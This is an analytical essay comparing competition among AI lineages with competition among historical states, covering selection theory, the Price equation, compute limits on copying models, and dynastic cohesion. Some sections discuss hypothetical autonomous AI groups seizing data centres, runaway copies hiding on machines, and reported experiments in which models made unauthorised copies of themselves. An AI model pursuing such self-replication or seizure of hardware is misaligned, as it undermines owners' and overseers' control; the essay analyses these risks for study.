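# How competition among AI systems would differ from competition among historical states

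## What is compared, and how selection for expansion works

For most of recorded history, political communities have competed for land, people and revenue, and some have grown by conquest. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to compete similarly for chips, electricity, money and influence. If conquest sometimes benefited states, would it benefit AI systems more or less?

A kingdom that seizes a neighbour's province gains taxpayers and recruits, but it also has to garrison the province, keep its generals loyal, hope for competent heirs and watch for other neighbours joining forces against it. An AI system that gains control of a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, which wouldn't need to be raised or paid, and this could make expansion easier. But the data centre's owner can cut the power, and the next version of the system may not try to expand.

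To hold expansionist values is to want to gain territory, resources or copies for their own sake. A polity (any organised political community that can act as a unit, from a city-state to an empire) can expand a good deal without holding such values, because expansion can serve any aim. For example, a government that cares only about safety may annex a border region because the river beyond it is easier to defend. The important long-run question is whether competition makes expansionist values more common, and that depends first on who is competing.

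### Three kinds of competitor

States and firms may use AI against one another. The competitors are then still familiar human organisations, and the values at stake are those of governments, boards and voters.

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are stored numbers that anyone with the file can copy exactly. Each running copy is an instance. A lineage consists of a model, its copies, and the successor models that developers or the model itself derive from it. Lineages may compete for use. A lineage grows when people run more of it or build more on it, even if no instance seeks growth.

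Autonomous AI groups would consist of instances that obtain computing power and act together with no human owner directing them. They come closest to historical states, because the group itself would hold the resources and decide how to use them.

People currently own the chips and choose which models run. Harris (2026) makes the same assumption in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, an AI may design its own successor, but people decide whether to run it, and a program's reproductive success is the amount of computing power they allot to its descendants. Under these conditions, an expansionist lineage gains nothing from its ambitions unless they please or deceive the people who allot computing power.

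Researchers disagree about how secure this arrangement is. In April 2026 three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge. They distinguished a "breeder" setting, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which evolution is uncontrolled. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind their paper, added that breeders will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode their control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thought the danger was overstated, and in *What Does AI Want?* he answers that it wants "nothing much".

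Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies. They grant that none of this is yet a result of evolution. The experiments also fall some way short of showing a population that persists on machines nobody controls, so "breeder" is still the right word for now. Both camps agree that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, a point Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine*. Nobody has supplied a way to tell when breeding under human control has become unsupervised reproduction, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds for that reason.

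### What selection requires

Selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers grow or survive become more common. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Unequal reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

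*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that the third condition is slightly too strict. It is enough that the trait is heritable, meaning that successors resemble their predecessors in it. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation, even if tall and short individuals then breed equally well.

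Lewontin says explicitly that inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic and that the units can be whole populations, so polities can meet his conditions. They differ in how much they prize conquest, and some absorb neighbours or plant colonies while others vanish. They also pass on their aims through schooling, custom and law, though with many errors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same conditions to AI to argue that selection will favour selfish systems. AI agents can differ in goals and planning ability, firms and armed forces adopt the ones that work best, and each generation copies or learns from the last. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse designs and data that worked well before.

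*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes both ordinary Darwinian selection among existing models and a Lamarckian route, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Lamarckian inheritance is easier for machines than for animals. States have always had something similar, since a ruler's son can study his father's campaigns.

Selection can occur even when people deliberately choose which models to use. Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as having no theoretical importance in biology, so a purchasing manager's choices can exert selection just as a drought can. Selection also doesn't require a fight over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than either can use, and the strain that divides faster still becomes a growing share of the population. An expansionist lineage could likewise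 come to predominate without attacking anyone, because more and more of the new chips went to it.

Selection can also favour a trait at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particles inside a cell, but cells left with only the mutant die. Similarly, a faction that favours war can win every promotion at court and then ruin the kingdom, and an AI model can spread through a firm's servers while driving away the firm's customers. Expansionist values can therefore do well among AI lineages and badly among the firms that run them.

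### The Price equation, with an example

Lewontin's conditions say when selection can occur. To see how far a trait will spread one needs some bookkeeping, and the standard tool is an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. In words, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. In symbols:

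Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait z is 1 for an expansionist polity or lineage and 0 for any other, so its average z̄ is the expansionists' share of the population. Relative fitness, w, is the factor by which a member's share of the population grows, and it averages 1 by definition. The covariance between the two, Cov(w, z), is positive when expansionists grow faster than the rest. Δz is the change in z from parent to offspring, and E(w Δz) is the average of that change, giving more weight to parents that leave more offspring.

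Suppose an expansionist type starts at 10% of the population, grows 10% more per generation than its rivals, and passes the trait to every heir, so the transmission term is zero. The ratio of expansionists to others starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the type reaches half the population after about 23 generations. For polities, at 25 years a generation, that would take about 576 years. For a lineage that produced a new generation every week, it would take about 23 weeks. The one-week generation is an assumption; at three months a generation, the same rise would take nearly six years.

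If a fifth of the heirs drop the trait in each generation, the type's growth factor relative to its rivals falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the type shrinks. In the first generation, the equation's selection term adds about 0.9 percentage points to the expansionists' 10% share, and its transmission term subtracts about 2.2, which leaves them at 8.7%. After 18 generations they are below 1%, even though they out-reproduce their rivals in every generation.

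Even if only one heir in twenty drops the trait, and no one else picks it up, the type spreads only to 45%. If more than about 9% of heirs drop it each generation, the type dies out.

Godfrey-Smith works through a similar case, devised by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. The rich have more children, and wealth runs in families with a heritability of 0.74, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel exactly, so the population stays as it was.

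Much therefore depends on how faithfully successors inherit their predecessors' values. Harris reaches a related result for AIs that design their successors. Without further assumptions, average fitness in his model need not rise and can even fall to zero. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges on the highest reachable value. His model leaves out communication between AIs, so it doesn't cover alliances or joint action, but it does suggest that exact copying affects whether fitness rises, as well as saving time.

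The speed-up in the example does not necessarily change which type wins. Hendrycks is right that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, but if every competitor goes through its generations a thousand times faster, the same type wins, only sooner. A difference in speed between rivals can change the outcome. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all leave exactly two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. After ten days the quick type has multiplied 1,024-fold and the slow one 32-fold. The quick type's only advantage is that it reproduces sooner, and an AI system competing with a human institution would have a large advantage of this kind.

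Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions and predicts nothing. It splits a change into two parts, but we still have to find out what w was, or argue about what it will be. The covariance also doesn't show whether a trait caused the selection or only occurred alongside the trait that did. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published after his death, gives the example of a prospector who picks samples by the visible gold in them. If silver occurs alongside the gold, he ends up with more silver too, without having looked for it. Similarly, a firm that picks models for competence could end up with more expansionist ones if the two traits happened to go together. They may not. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy,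 so expansionist values would carry no inherent advantage.

### The old checks and the proposed differences

The example held the expansionists' 10% advantage fixed for 23 generations. Real conquerors seldom kept such a steady advantage, in large part because of four checks. Populations grew slowly, so a conqueror might wait decades for enough settlers and soldiers to hold what he had taken. Cohesion, the willingness of a group's members to act together and make sacrifices for it, tended to fade as heirs and generals developed aims of their own. Overstretch set in when a power took on more commitments than its resources could sustain. Weaker powers also turned to balancing, forming coalitions or arming themselves to stop the strongest from dominating.

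Set against these are five ways in which AI systems might differ:

- Copying a set of weights is cheap next to raising and training a person.
- An AI system need not change between generations, because a copy can have the same weights as the original.
- AI systems can act and respond much faster than a court or a ministry.
- A very large number of instances may run under one set of aims.
- AI systems may be able to prove that they will keep a commitment, for example by opening their code to a rival's inspection.

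Slow population growth, overstretch and balancing all lowered w for the expansionists, and easy copying bears most directly on the first. Loss of cohesion both slowed growth and interrupted inheritance. Copying without change would push the transmission term towards zero. On the figures above, that would help the type more than doubling its growth advantage, because a type that grows 20% more per generation but loses a fifth of its heirs still shrinks (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

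Provable commitments fit the pattern less well, because the problem they would solve caused wars rather than limiting them. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. For example, a rising power may offer its neighbour peace on today's terms, which would leave both better off than a war would. But the neighbour knows that in twenty years the rising power will be strong enough to demand more, so it may prefer to fight while it can still win. AI systems that could prove they would keep their promises might avoid this problem, and an expansionist would then have fewer wars to win. Members of a coalition could also bind themselves to stay in it, which would make balancing stronger.

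How strongly history favoured expansionist polities is disputed. Price wrote in passing of "political selection in the rise of Macedonia, Rome, and Muscovy", and such a list is easy to extend, but it leaves out the conquerors who failed. Even Macedonia is an awkward example, since Alexander's generals had divided his empire within a generation of his death. Hendrycks cites Nazism as an ideology that drove its followers to war to impose it on others and led to the deaths of millions of Germans. In biology, Lewontin remarked in 1970 that theories of selection among whole populations had won wide acceptance with almost no direct evidence, and polities are harder to count than animals. The 10% advantage in the example is an invented figure, and for many periods of history it is debatable whether expansionist polities had an advantage or a disadvantage.

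## Settlers and AI agents: the effect of cheap copying

Of the historical limits on competition among states, slow population growth seems the one that cheap copying is most likely to remove. Even the fast-growing population of British colonists in North America took 20 to 25 years to double, Benjamin Franklin estimated in 1751. He gave his reasons in *Observations concerning the Increase of Mankind*, which the National Humanities Center's *Two Americans on Trade and the Colonies’ Value to Great Britain* reprints in full.

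### What held the colonists back

Franklin estimated that Europe had one marriage a year for every hundred people and four births per marriage. In America, land was so cheap that a labourer could soon buy a farm and support a family, so people married younger and more often. He estimated two marriages a year per hundred people there, with eight births each. If half of those children grew up, and couples married at about 20, each couple left four adults and the population doubled every 20 years. At the same survival rate, Europe's four births per marriage would leave only two adults per couple, so the population would not grow. Later in the essay, he used a more cautious doubling time of 25 years, or about 2.8% growth a year.

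Most of this growth came from births rather than migration. Franklin put the English population of North America at over a million, but thought scarcely 80,000 people had come by sea. Growing from 80,000 to a million takes 3.6 doublings, or about 91 years at 25 years each, which fits his remark that the English had been there little more than a century. These figures were rough guesses, but according to Impicciatore's *Causes and consequences of population growth*, Franklin's essay greatly influenced Thomas Malthus as he prepared the second edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population*.

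Even the colonists could not multiply faster than births and childhood allowed. A settler needed nearly 20 years of food, care and training before he could run a farm or carry a musket, and his children had to learn the same skills from the start. Food supply set the upper limit on their numbers. Franklin thought plants and animals would multiply without limit if they didn't crowd each other and interfere with each other's means of subsistence. He considered Europe already full in this sense, and he urged Britain to secure more American territory because its population needed room to grow.

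The delay mattered most for armies. Charles XII of Sweden lost more than 20,000 soldiers, killed or captured, at the battle of Poltava in 1709 and in the surrender that followed. A boy born in Sweden that year turned 18 in 1727, six years after the war had ended. Charles raised new armies, but only from men and boys who were already alive. Franklin asked who could still find the gap that the "Plague of Heroism" had left in the population of Sweden or France 40 years earlier. Populations recovered, but usually too late to help in the war that had reduced them.

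Franklin expected the colonies' growth to make Britain stronger. He pointed out that colonial privateers in the most recent war had more men and guns than the whole navy of Elizabeth I. The colonies' population had doubled by 1776, when they declared independence. Copies of an AI model might be less inclined than the colonies were to break away if they all shared the same aims.

### Copying a model and running it

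A new copy of an AI model doesn't need years to grow up, as a person does. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, fits into about 500 gigabytes, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. A file of that size takes 40 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Training the model costs far more than copying it, but the developer pays for training only once, however many copies it runs. Many models can be copied without theft because they are open, meaning anyone can download their weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put open models only four months behind the best closed ones.

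In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a firm with one outstanding AI engineer could have a million, each with the same skills and judgement. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, which human firms can't do because people can't be copied. Computing power would still limit the number of copies, and Patel argues that it would become the scarce resource once finding and training talent was no longer a problem. He gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

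A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of writing, the hardware moves the weights from memory to the processors, along with a stored record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Thousands of instances on the same machine can share one set of weights, so an extra instance doesn't need its own copy. It does need its own cache and a share of the processors' time. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 265 megabytes at a length of 8,500 tokens.

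Instances can therefore crowd each other much as Franklin's plants did. In Epoch AI's model of an idealised rack of 72 Nvidia chips handling short requests, total output rose with each extra user up to about 870. Beyond that, the processors were fully busy, and each further user only slowed the others down.

### How many instances fit in a data centre

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate for a large site. It rests on these assumptions:

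- The site has 1,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips, with 72 chips in each, and every rack performs at the average for the two types.
- Every instance runs Kimi K2.6, with its weights stored at 4 bits each.
- Each instance gets 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable.
- Each request has 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, and instances work without a break.
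- The site does nothing else, and no chips are out of order.

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks, which accounted for roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated their combined output using a model it had corrected against real tests. Dividing that estimate by 48,000 gives the output of one rack, and dividing again by 35 gives the number of instances per rack.

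| Input per request | Output of all 48,000 racks (tokens per second) | Output of one rack (tokens per second) | Instances per rack | Instances in 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 | 12 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 | 300,000 |

The middle row is closest to an ordinary coding agent. It gives 3.6 million instances, over three times the English population of North America in 1751, and the site could start them within minutes of receiving the file. An instance is not equivalent to a settler, since it can't build a road, and whether it is worth more or less than an office worker depends on the task.

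The true number could be much lower or higher. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, a stronger closed model, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. If a model needed five times the hardware per token, every figure in the last column would fall to a fifth. But agents often wait while a program runs, so a site could host more of them than it could if they all generated text continuously.

Each instance also costs money while it runs. At 35 tokens per second, it writes about 3 million tokens a day. That output would cost about $12 at Kimi K2.6's list price of $4 per million output tokens, or about $90 at GPT-5.5's price, before any charge for input. A farmer's grown children could feed themselves and even add to the family's land, but an AI instance keeps running only while someone pays for it or it earns enough to pay for itself.

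Actual fleets are much smaller than the table would allow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing figures on its internal use of AI in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. On the assumptions above, 30,000 instances would fill about eight racks at the middle length and about a hundred at the longest. Anthropic's own models may well need more racks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something besides the number of chips limits the size of the fleet.

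An AI company's internal agents compete with its customers for the same chips. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours to manage demand, so every internal agent displaces paying work. Human attention is scarce too. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a researcher worked, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. But on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in more than half the time. Copying an agent takes seconds, but the copies still need help from researchers, who can't be copied. This limit will loosen if agents become more reliable, and OpenAI warned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine the pace of its experiments.

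### Chips, memory and electricity

The supply of hardware has grown far faster than any human population. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that the world's stock in January was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, capacity doubles in under seven months, while the colonists' population took 25 years to double.

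Growth in computing power may be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the amount chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate continued, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant.

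Agents are especially limited by memory. An agent working through a large body of code has a long cache, which the hardware has to hold and read back at every step. The processors also have to relate each new token to everything before it. Together, these demands explain why the figure in the last row of the table is 40 times smaller than the one in the first. According to Epoch AI, memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

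Electricity is harder to multiply than chips. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses. Assuming each rack in the example drew 150 kilowatts with its cooling, the site would need 150 megawatts, or about 1.5% of that total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these trends imply about 40% more computing per watt each year. Builders need new electricity supply for the rest of the growth, and at that pace the largest site's power needs would rise tenfold in under three years.

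Data centres depend on a few suppliers. One firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more. New factories take years to build, so even a very rich buyer can't get many more chips next month than the existing factories can make.

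Meanwhile, the number of tokens that people and firms use has grown about tenfold a year by the measures Epoch AI could find, though it warns that these are imperfect and don't distinguish large models from small ones. It estimated that software engineers alone could demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, while the racks in the table could produce only 500 million for the longest inputs. With demand outpacing supply, a lineage that wants many more copies has to outbid someone else for the chips to run them.

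### Can AI systems spread by themselves?

All of this concerns copies that people choose to run. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models' success rate on the component skills of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran these tests in controlled settings and cautioned against assuming that models could do the same under real conditions.

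Each GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 needs at least three of them just to hold its weights. Most such chips sit in data centres whose owners track electricity costs and rent out the capacity. A runaway copy would have to obtain these machines and keep them for months without anyone noticing or objecting. Smaller models could run undetected in more places, and earning money to rent machines openly might be easier than hiding. But a model that succeeded in copying itself would then have the same problem as every AI company, which can make plenty of copies but has too few chips to run them.

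### Captured chips and conquered people

If hardware limits the growth of AI agents, taking someone else's becomes tempting. Franklin described how conquerors increased their own population. They took public offices and lived on tribute from the conquered, who could then afford fewer marriages and slowly dwindled. His example was the Saxons, who drove the Britons into Wales and increased on the abandoned land "'till the Island became full of English". Growth by conquest took generations, during which the conquerors had to govern people who had good reason to hate them.

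An AI system that captured a data centre could fill it with its own copies the same day. Nothing of the previous AI need remain, so there would be no old loyalties to win over and no language or customs to outlast the conquest. The victor could therefore grow without diluting its values. By contrast, immigrants who enlarge a state also change the culture it passes on. Franklin worried that German immigrants would soon be numerous enough to "Germanize us" in Pennsylvania.

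The Saxon conquest of England was hard to undo once the country was full of Saxons. If a victor fills a captured data centre with three million instances of its model, however, an owner who gets back into the building can delete them and load its own model just as fast. Much "conquest" of this sort needs no violence. A cloud company can switch its chips from one model to another overnight because the second is cheaper, and switch back a week later.

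Defenders can also destroy what an attacker hopes to capture. Data centres can't move, and they depend on cables, transformers and cooling systems that a retreating owner could wreck. Sabotage would hurt an AI group very differently from the way Poltava hurt Sweden, because the group could restore lost instances from a stored file in minutes but would have to wait for factories to replace wrecked chips. An attacker who understood this would target the machinery rather than the instances.

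Captured chips also age without reproducing, unlike settlers on new land, who could double their numbers every 25 years with no help from the country that had lost the land. The world's stock of computing power is growing 3.4-fold a year, so if an AI group seized a tenth of it and got no more, its share would fall to about 3% after one year and below 1% after two. To hold its position, the group would need new chips, so it would have to deal with the suppliers or capture them too. A captured chip factory would be of little use if its engineers quit or its foreign suppliers stopped sending machines and materials. A state that seized a factory would have much the same problem, though it could offer its suppliers other things in exchange.

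Seizing hardware is therefore most worthwhile when supply has stopped growing. While supply triples every year, a competitor with money will often do better to order new chips than to fight for old ones that will soon be a small share of the total. If power shortages or slow factories brought growth near zero, a competitor that seized a tenth of all hardware would keep about that share for as long as the machines lasted.

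### What scarce hardware would select for

AI agents are easy to copy, so hardware limits the growth of AI systems as population limited the growth of historical states. The supply of hardware grows much faster than populations did, which favours any competitor that can get chips. Whether it also favours expansionist values depends on how competitors get the chips.

Franklin noticed that a limit of this kind could favour particular values. He thought a religious sect that treated frugality and industry as duties, and raised its children to do the same, would increase faster than any other sect in Britain. Its members could support larger families on what they earned, so this would happen even if they had no wish to outnumber anyone.

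As long as people own the hardware, AI lineages are in a similar position. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they give chips to the models that earn or save them the most money. A lineage that does more useful work per chip will spread. As in Harris's model, a wish to spread does not by itself get a lineage more chips, and the lineage might lose some if its models used computing power on copies that nobody asked for.

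Autonomous AI groups that held their own hardware would face stronger pressure to expand. Each could always fill another rack with copies, so no capacity would sit idle, and a group could grow faster than the total supply of hardware only by buying or seizing a larger share. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge was sceptical of the fear that AIs which replicate very quickly would compete until they cared only about growth. He pointed out that plankton compete in this way, yet no one species has displaced the rest. He explained that finite energy forces each species to specialise, and any species that spreads too far creates pressure on others to evolve against it. He also argued that competition had produced much of what people value, including cooperation and the punishment of cheats.

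Plankton are a good counterexample to the claim that one type must end up with everything, since thousands of species can share a sea. They are less reassuring about expansion itself, because each of those species may still multiply whenever it has enough light and nutrients.

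## Ibn Khaldun's dynasties: loss of cohesion over generations

A conqueror with enough settlers and soldiers still needed them to act together, and in many dynasties their willingness to do so faded. Ibn Khaldun, a scholar and judge born in Tunis in 1332, built a theory of history on this observation. In the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his world history, he argued that groups win power through *asabiya*, which roughly means cohesion and is translated as "group feeling" or "solidarity." He argued that holding power then destroys this cohesion.

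### Three generations

In the passage *Empires have Their Natural Term*, Ibn Khaldun wrote that an empire seldom outlives three generations. The first generation consists of nomads who are used to hardship. They share their glory, fight for one another and defeat their neighbours. The second generation settles down and grows rich. Its ruler starts to keep honour and power for himself, and the other families get used to obeying him, though they still remember how their fathers lived. The third generation has forgotten that way of life and expects the state to protect it, so the ruler has to hire outsiders to fight.

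ZNetwork's *The Political Economy of Ibn Khaldun’s Philosophy of History in the Muqaddimah* describes a cycle of about 120 years in which luxury also leads to wasteful spending that bankrupts the regime, which then overtaxes its people. Another group comes out of the desert with its cohesion intact and takes over, and the same thing happens to it.

Hired soldiers create a principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting a delegate to pursue the aims of those it acts for. In the ninth century, the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq came to rely on Turkish slave soldiers. In 861 some of these soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and for years afterwards their commanders installed and deposed his successors.

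If Ibn Khaldun was right, loss of cohesion mainly limited conquerors. A poor tribe that never conquered anyone could stay cohesive for centuries, while a tribe that took a rich province would begin to lose its advantage within a generation. An AI system that avoided this kind of decay would therefore be free of a limit that applied especially to successful expansionists.

### Turchin's model

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, made the theory precise in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He added the idea that cohesion grows on frontiers, where people face a rival group, and declines in the safe interior. His simulation divides the world into a grid of regions, each of which is independent or belongs to an empire. Each region has a level of cohesion, S, between 0 and 1. *Model 12*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, goes through these steps in every time period:

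1. **Cohesion changes.** If a region borders a different empire, its cohesion rises to S + r₀S(1 − S). Otherwise it falls to S − δS. Turchin set r₀ at 0.2 and δ at 0.1.
2. **Regions attack their neighbours.** A region's power is P = A × S̄ × e^(−d/h). Here A is the number of regions in its empire, S̄ is their average cohesion, d is the distance to the empire's centre, and h sets how far power reaches.
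3. **Territory changes hands.** An attack succeeds if the attacker's power exceeds the defender's by more than 0.1. The defeated region joins the attacker's empire, and its cohesion becomes the average of its own and the attacker's.
4. **Weak empires dissolve.** If an empire's average cohesion drops below 0.003, all its regions become independent.

The factor S(1 − S) makes cohesion grow slowly at first, when there are few cooperators, and slowly again near its maximum, when few free-riders are left to convert. A frontier region that starts at 0.1 passes 0.5 after 12 periods. An interior region loses a tenth of its remaining cohesion each period, so it loses half in about seven periods.

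As an empire grows, a larger share of its regions lies in the interior. In a square empire of 4 × 4 regions, 12 of the 16 are on the border, compared with only 36 of the 100 in a 10 × 10 empire. The larger empire has more resources, but most of its regions are in the interior and losing cohesion.

Distance makes this worse. With h = 2, as in the tutorial, power falls to 37% two regions from the centre. If the 10 × 10 empire has an average cohesion of 0.2, the power of a corner region is about 0.83, and an independent neighbour with a cohesion of 0.5 (and therefore a power of 0.5) can't take it. If the average falls to 0.08, the corner's power drops to about 0.33 and the neighbour can take it. The neighbour then starts a new empire, with high cohesion and a long frontier.

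Course notes in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 6* describe a model in which h is the reach of an empire's power. At h = 0.7, several medium-sized, fairly stable empires formed. At h = 3, very large empires rose and collapsed, and sometimes every empire disappeared. Better communications, which extend this reach, therefore made empires larger but less stable, as long as their interiors kept losing cohesion.

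Turchin found that his simulated empires rose and fell much as real ones in Asia had over 600 years. He warned that the match proved nothing about the cause, since many mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that cohesion declines. To test that assumption, we need to know whether states become more fragile as they age.

### Do states age?

People have a natural term of life. A person's risk of dying doubles about every 6–7 years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If empires had a natural term in the same sense, their risk of collapse should climb steeply as they neared its end.

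Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found no such rise in the risk of collapse. The lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under this distribution, the chance of lasting at least t years is e^(−t/220), and the risk doesn't depend on age. An empire has about a 4.4% chance of ending in the next ten years whether it is 20 years old or 200.

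Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* printed Arbesman's data on 41 empires. In that list, 22 lasted more than 120 years, and Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted a thousand. Ibn Khaldun's "seldom" is therefore too strong for empires in general, but he was writing mainly about dynasties, and an empire can outlive several of them.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210. A standard test did not reject an exponential distribution (p = 0.71), though he notes that this doesn't prove the distribution is exponential. He also estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then stayed at that size until they collapsed, so any loss of cohesion was not visible in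 their size. Those that lasted longer shrank noticeably towards the end.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. It applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age, to premodern states in two databases. The samples were 324 states in MOROS and 291 polities in Seshat, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In both, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper lists environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Loss of cohesion could link some of these to collapse, but the study didn't measure cohesion.

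The two results differ mainly on young states, for which the records are worst. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) considered the possibility that the risk is constant but short-lived states often went unrecorded. A state that fell after a few years might leave few traces, or historians might classify it as a revolt. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat data once per century, so a brief state could begin and end between two samples.

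Wand supposed that a state lasting t years has a chance of 1 − e^(−λₚt) of entering the data, where a larger λₚ means better records. The lifetimes in the data then follow

f(t) ∝ e^(−λₛt) × (1 − e^(−λₚt)),

where λₛ is the constant risk of collapse. If λₚ were one per century, for example, a state that lasted 10 years would have about a 10% chance of being counted, and one that lasted 200 years would have 86%. The data would contain suspiciously few early deaths, just as if young states were unusually robust.

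On the MOROS data, this explanation fitted almost as well as rising risk. The two differed by only about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits for its number of parameters, and Wand calls a gap of that size negligible. The gap was slightly larger on the Seshat data. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result, and it has some support that doesn't depend on counting states. Resilience reports that among the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, each recovery from a crisis was slower than the last, but this evidence covers only four crises in one region.

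A constant average risk doesn't rule out ageing either, because fragile states tend to collapse first. Suppose half of all states have a 1% risk of collapse each year and half have 0.25%. The average starts at about 0.63%. After 200 years, most survivors are from the lower-risk half and the average has fallen to about 0.39%, though no state's own risk has changed. If the average stays flat in real data, some states may have been getting weaker while the loss of the most fragile ones kept the average from rising.

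The databases also differ in what they count as an ending. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes changes of dynasty in China and Rome's change from republic to empire, while Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as a single empire that lasted more than a thousand years. A change of dynasty is closer to what Ibn Khaldun meant, but it may leave the state's territory and aims intact.

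The studies can therefore be reconciled. None of them finds that old states keep growing more fragile with age, as old people do, and the evidence that young states grow more fragile is weak enough that gaps in the records could explain it. Cohesion may still have declined in many dynasties, but that can't be determined from lifetimes alone. Another simulation, in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, produces lifetimes of about 200 years through a different mechanism: the elite grows until there are too few positions for its members.

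### Succession crises

States could also break up because a ruler died, even while cohesion was high. The Mongols were still conquering when their Great Khan, Möngke, died in 1259. They had no accepted way to choose between two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, who both claimed the throne and fought a civil war until 1264. The western khanates became independent.

Succession crises would produce something close to the constant risk that Arbesman found. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes a study of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, whose reigns ended at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years, which implies an average reign of about 14 years. If reigns everywhere had been this long and one succession in 15 destroyed a state, states would last about 216 years on average, and an old state would be no more likely to fall than a young one. The one-in-15 figure is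 made up to fit Arbesman's result, but it shows that rare failures at succession would be enough to produce it, even if states did not decline between successions.

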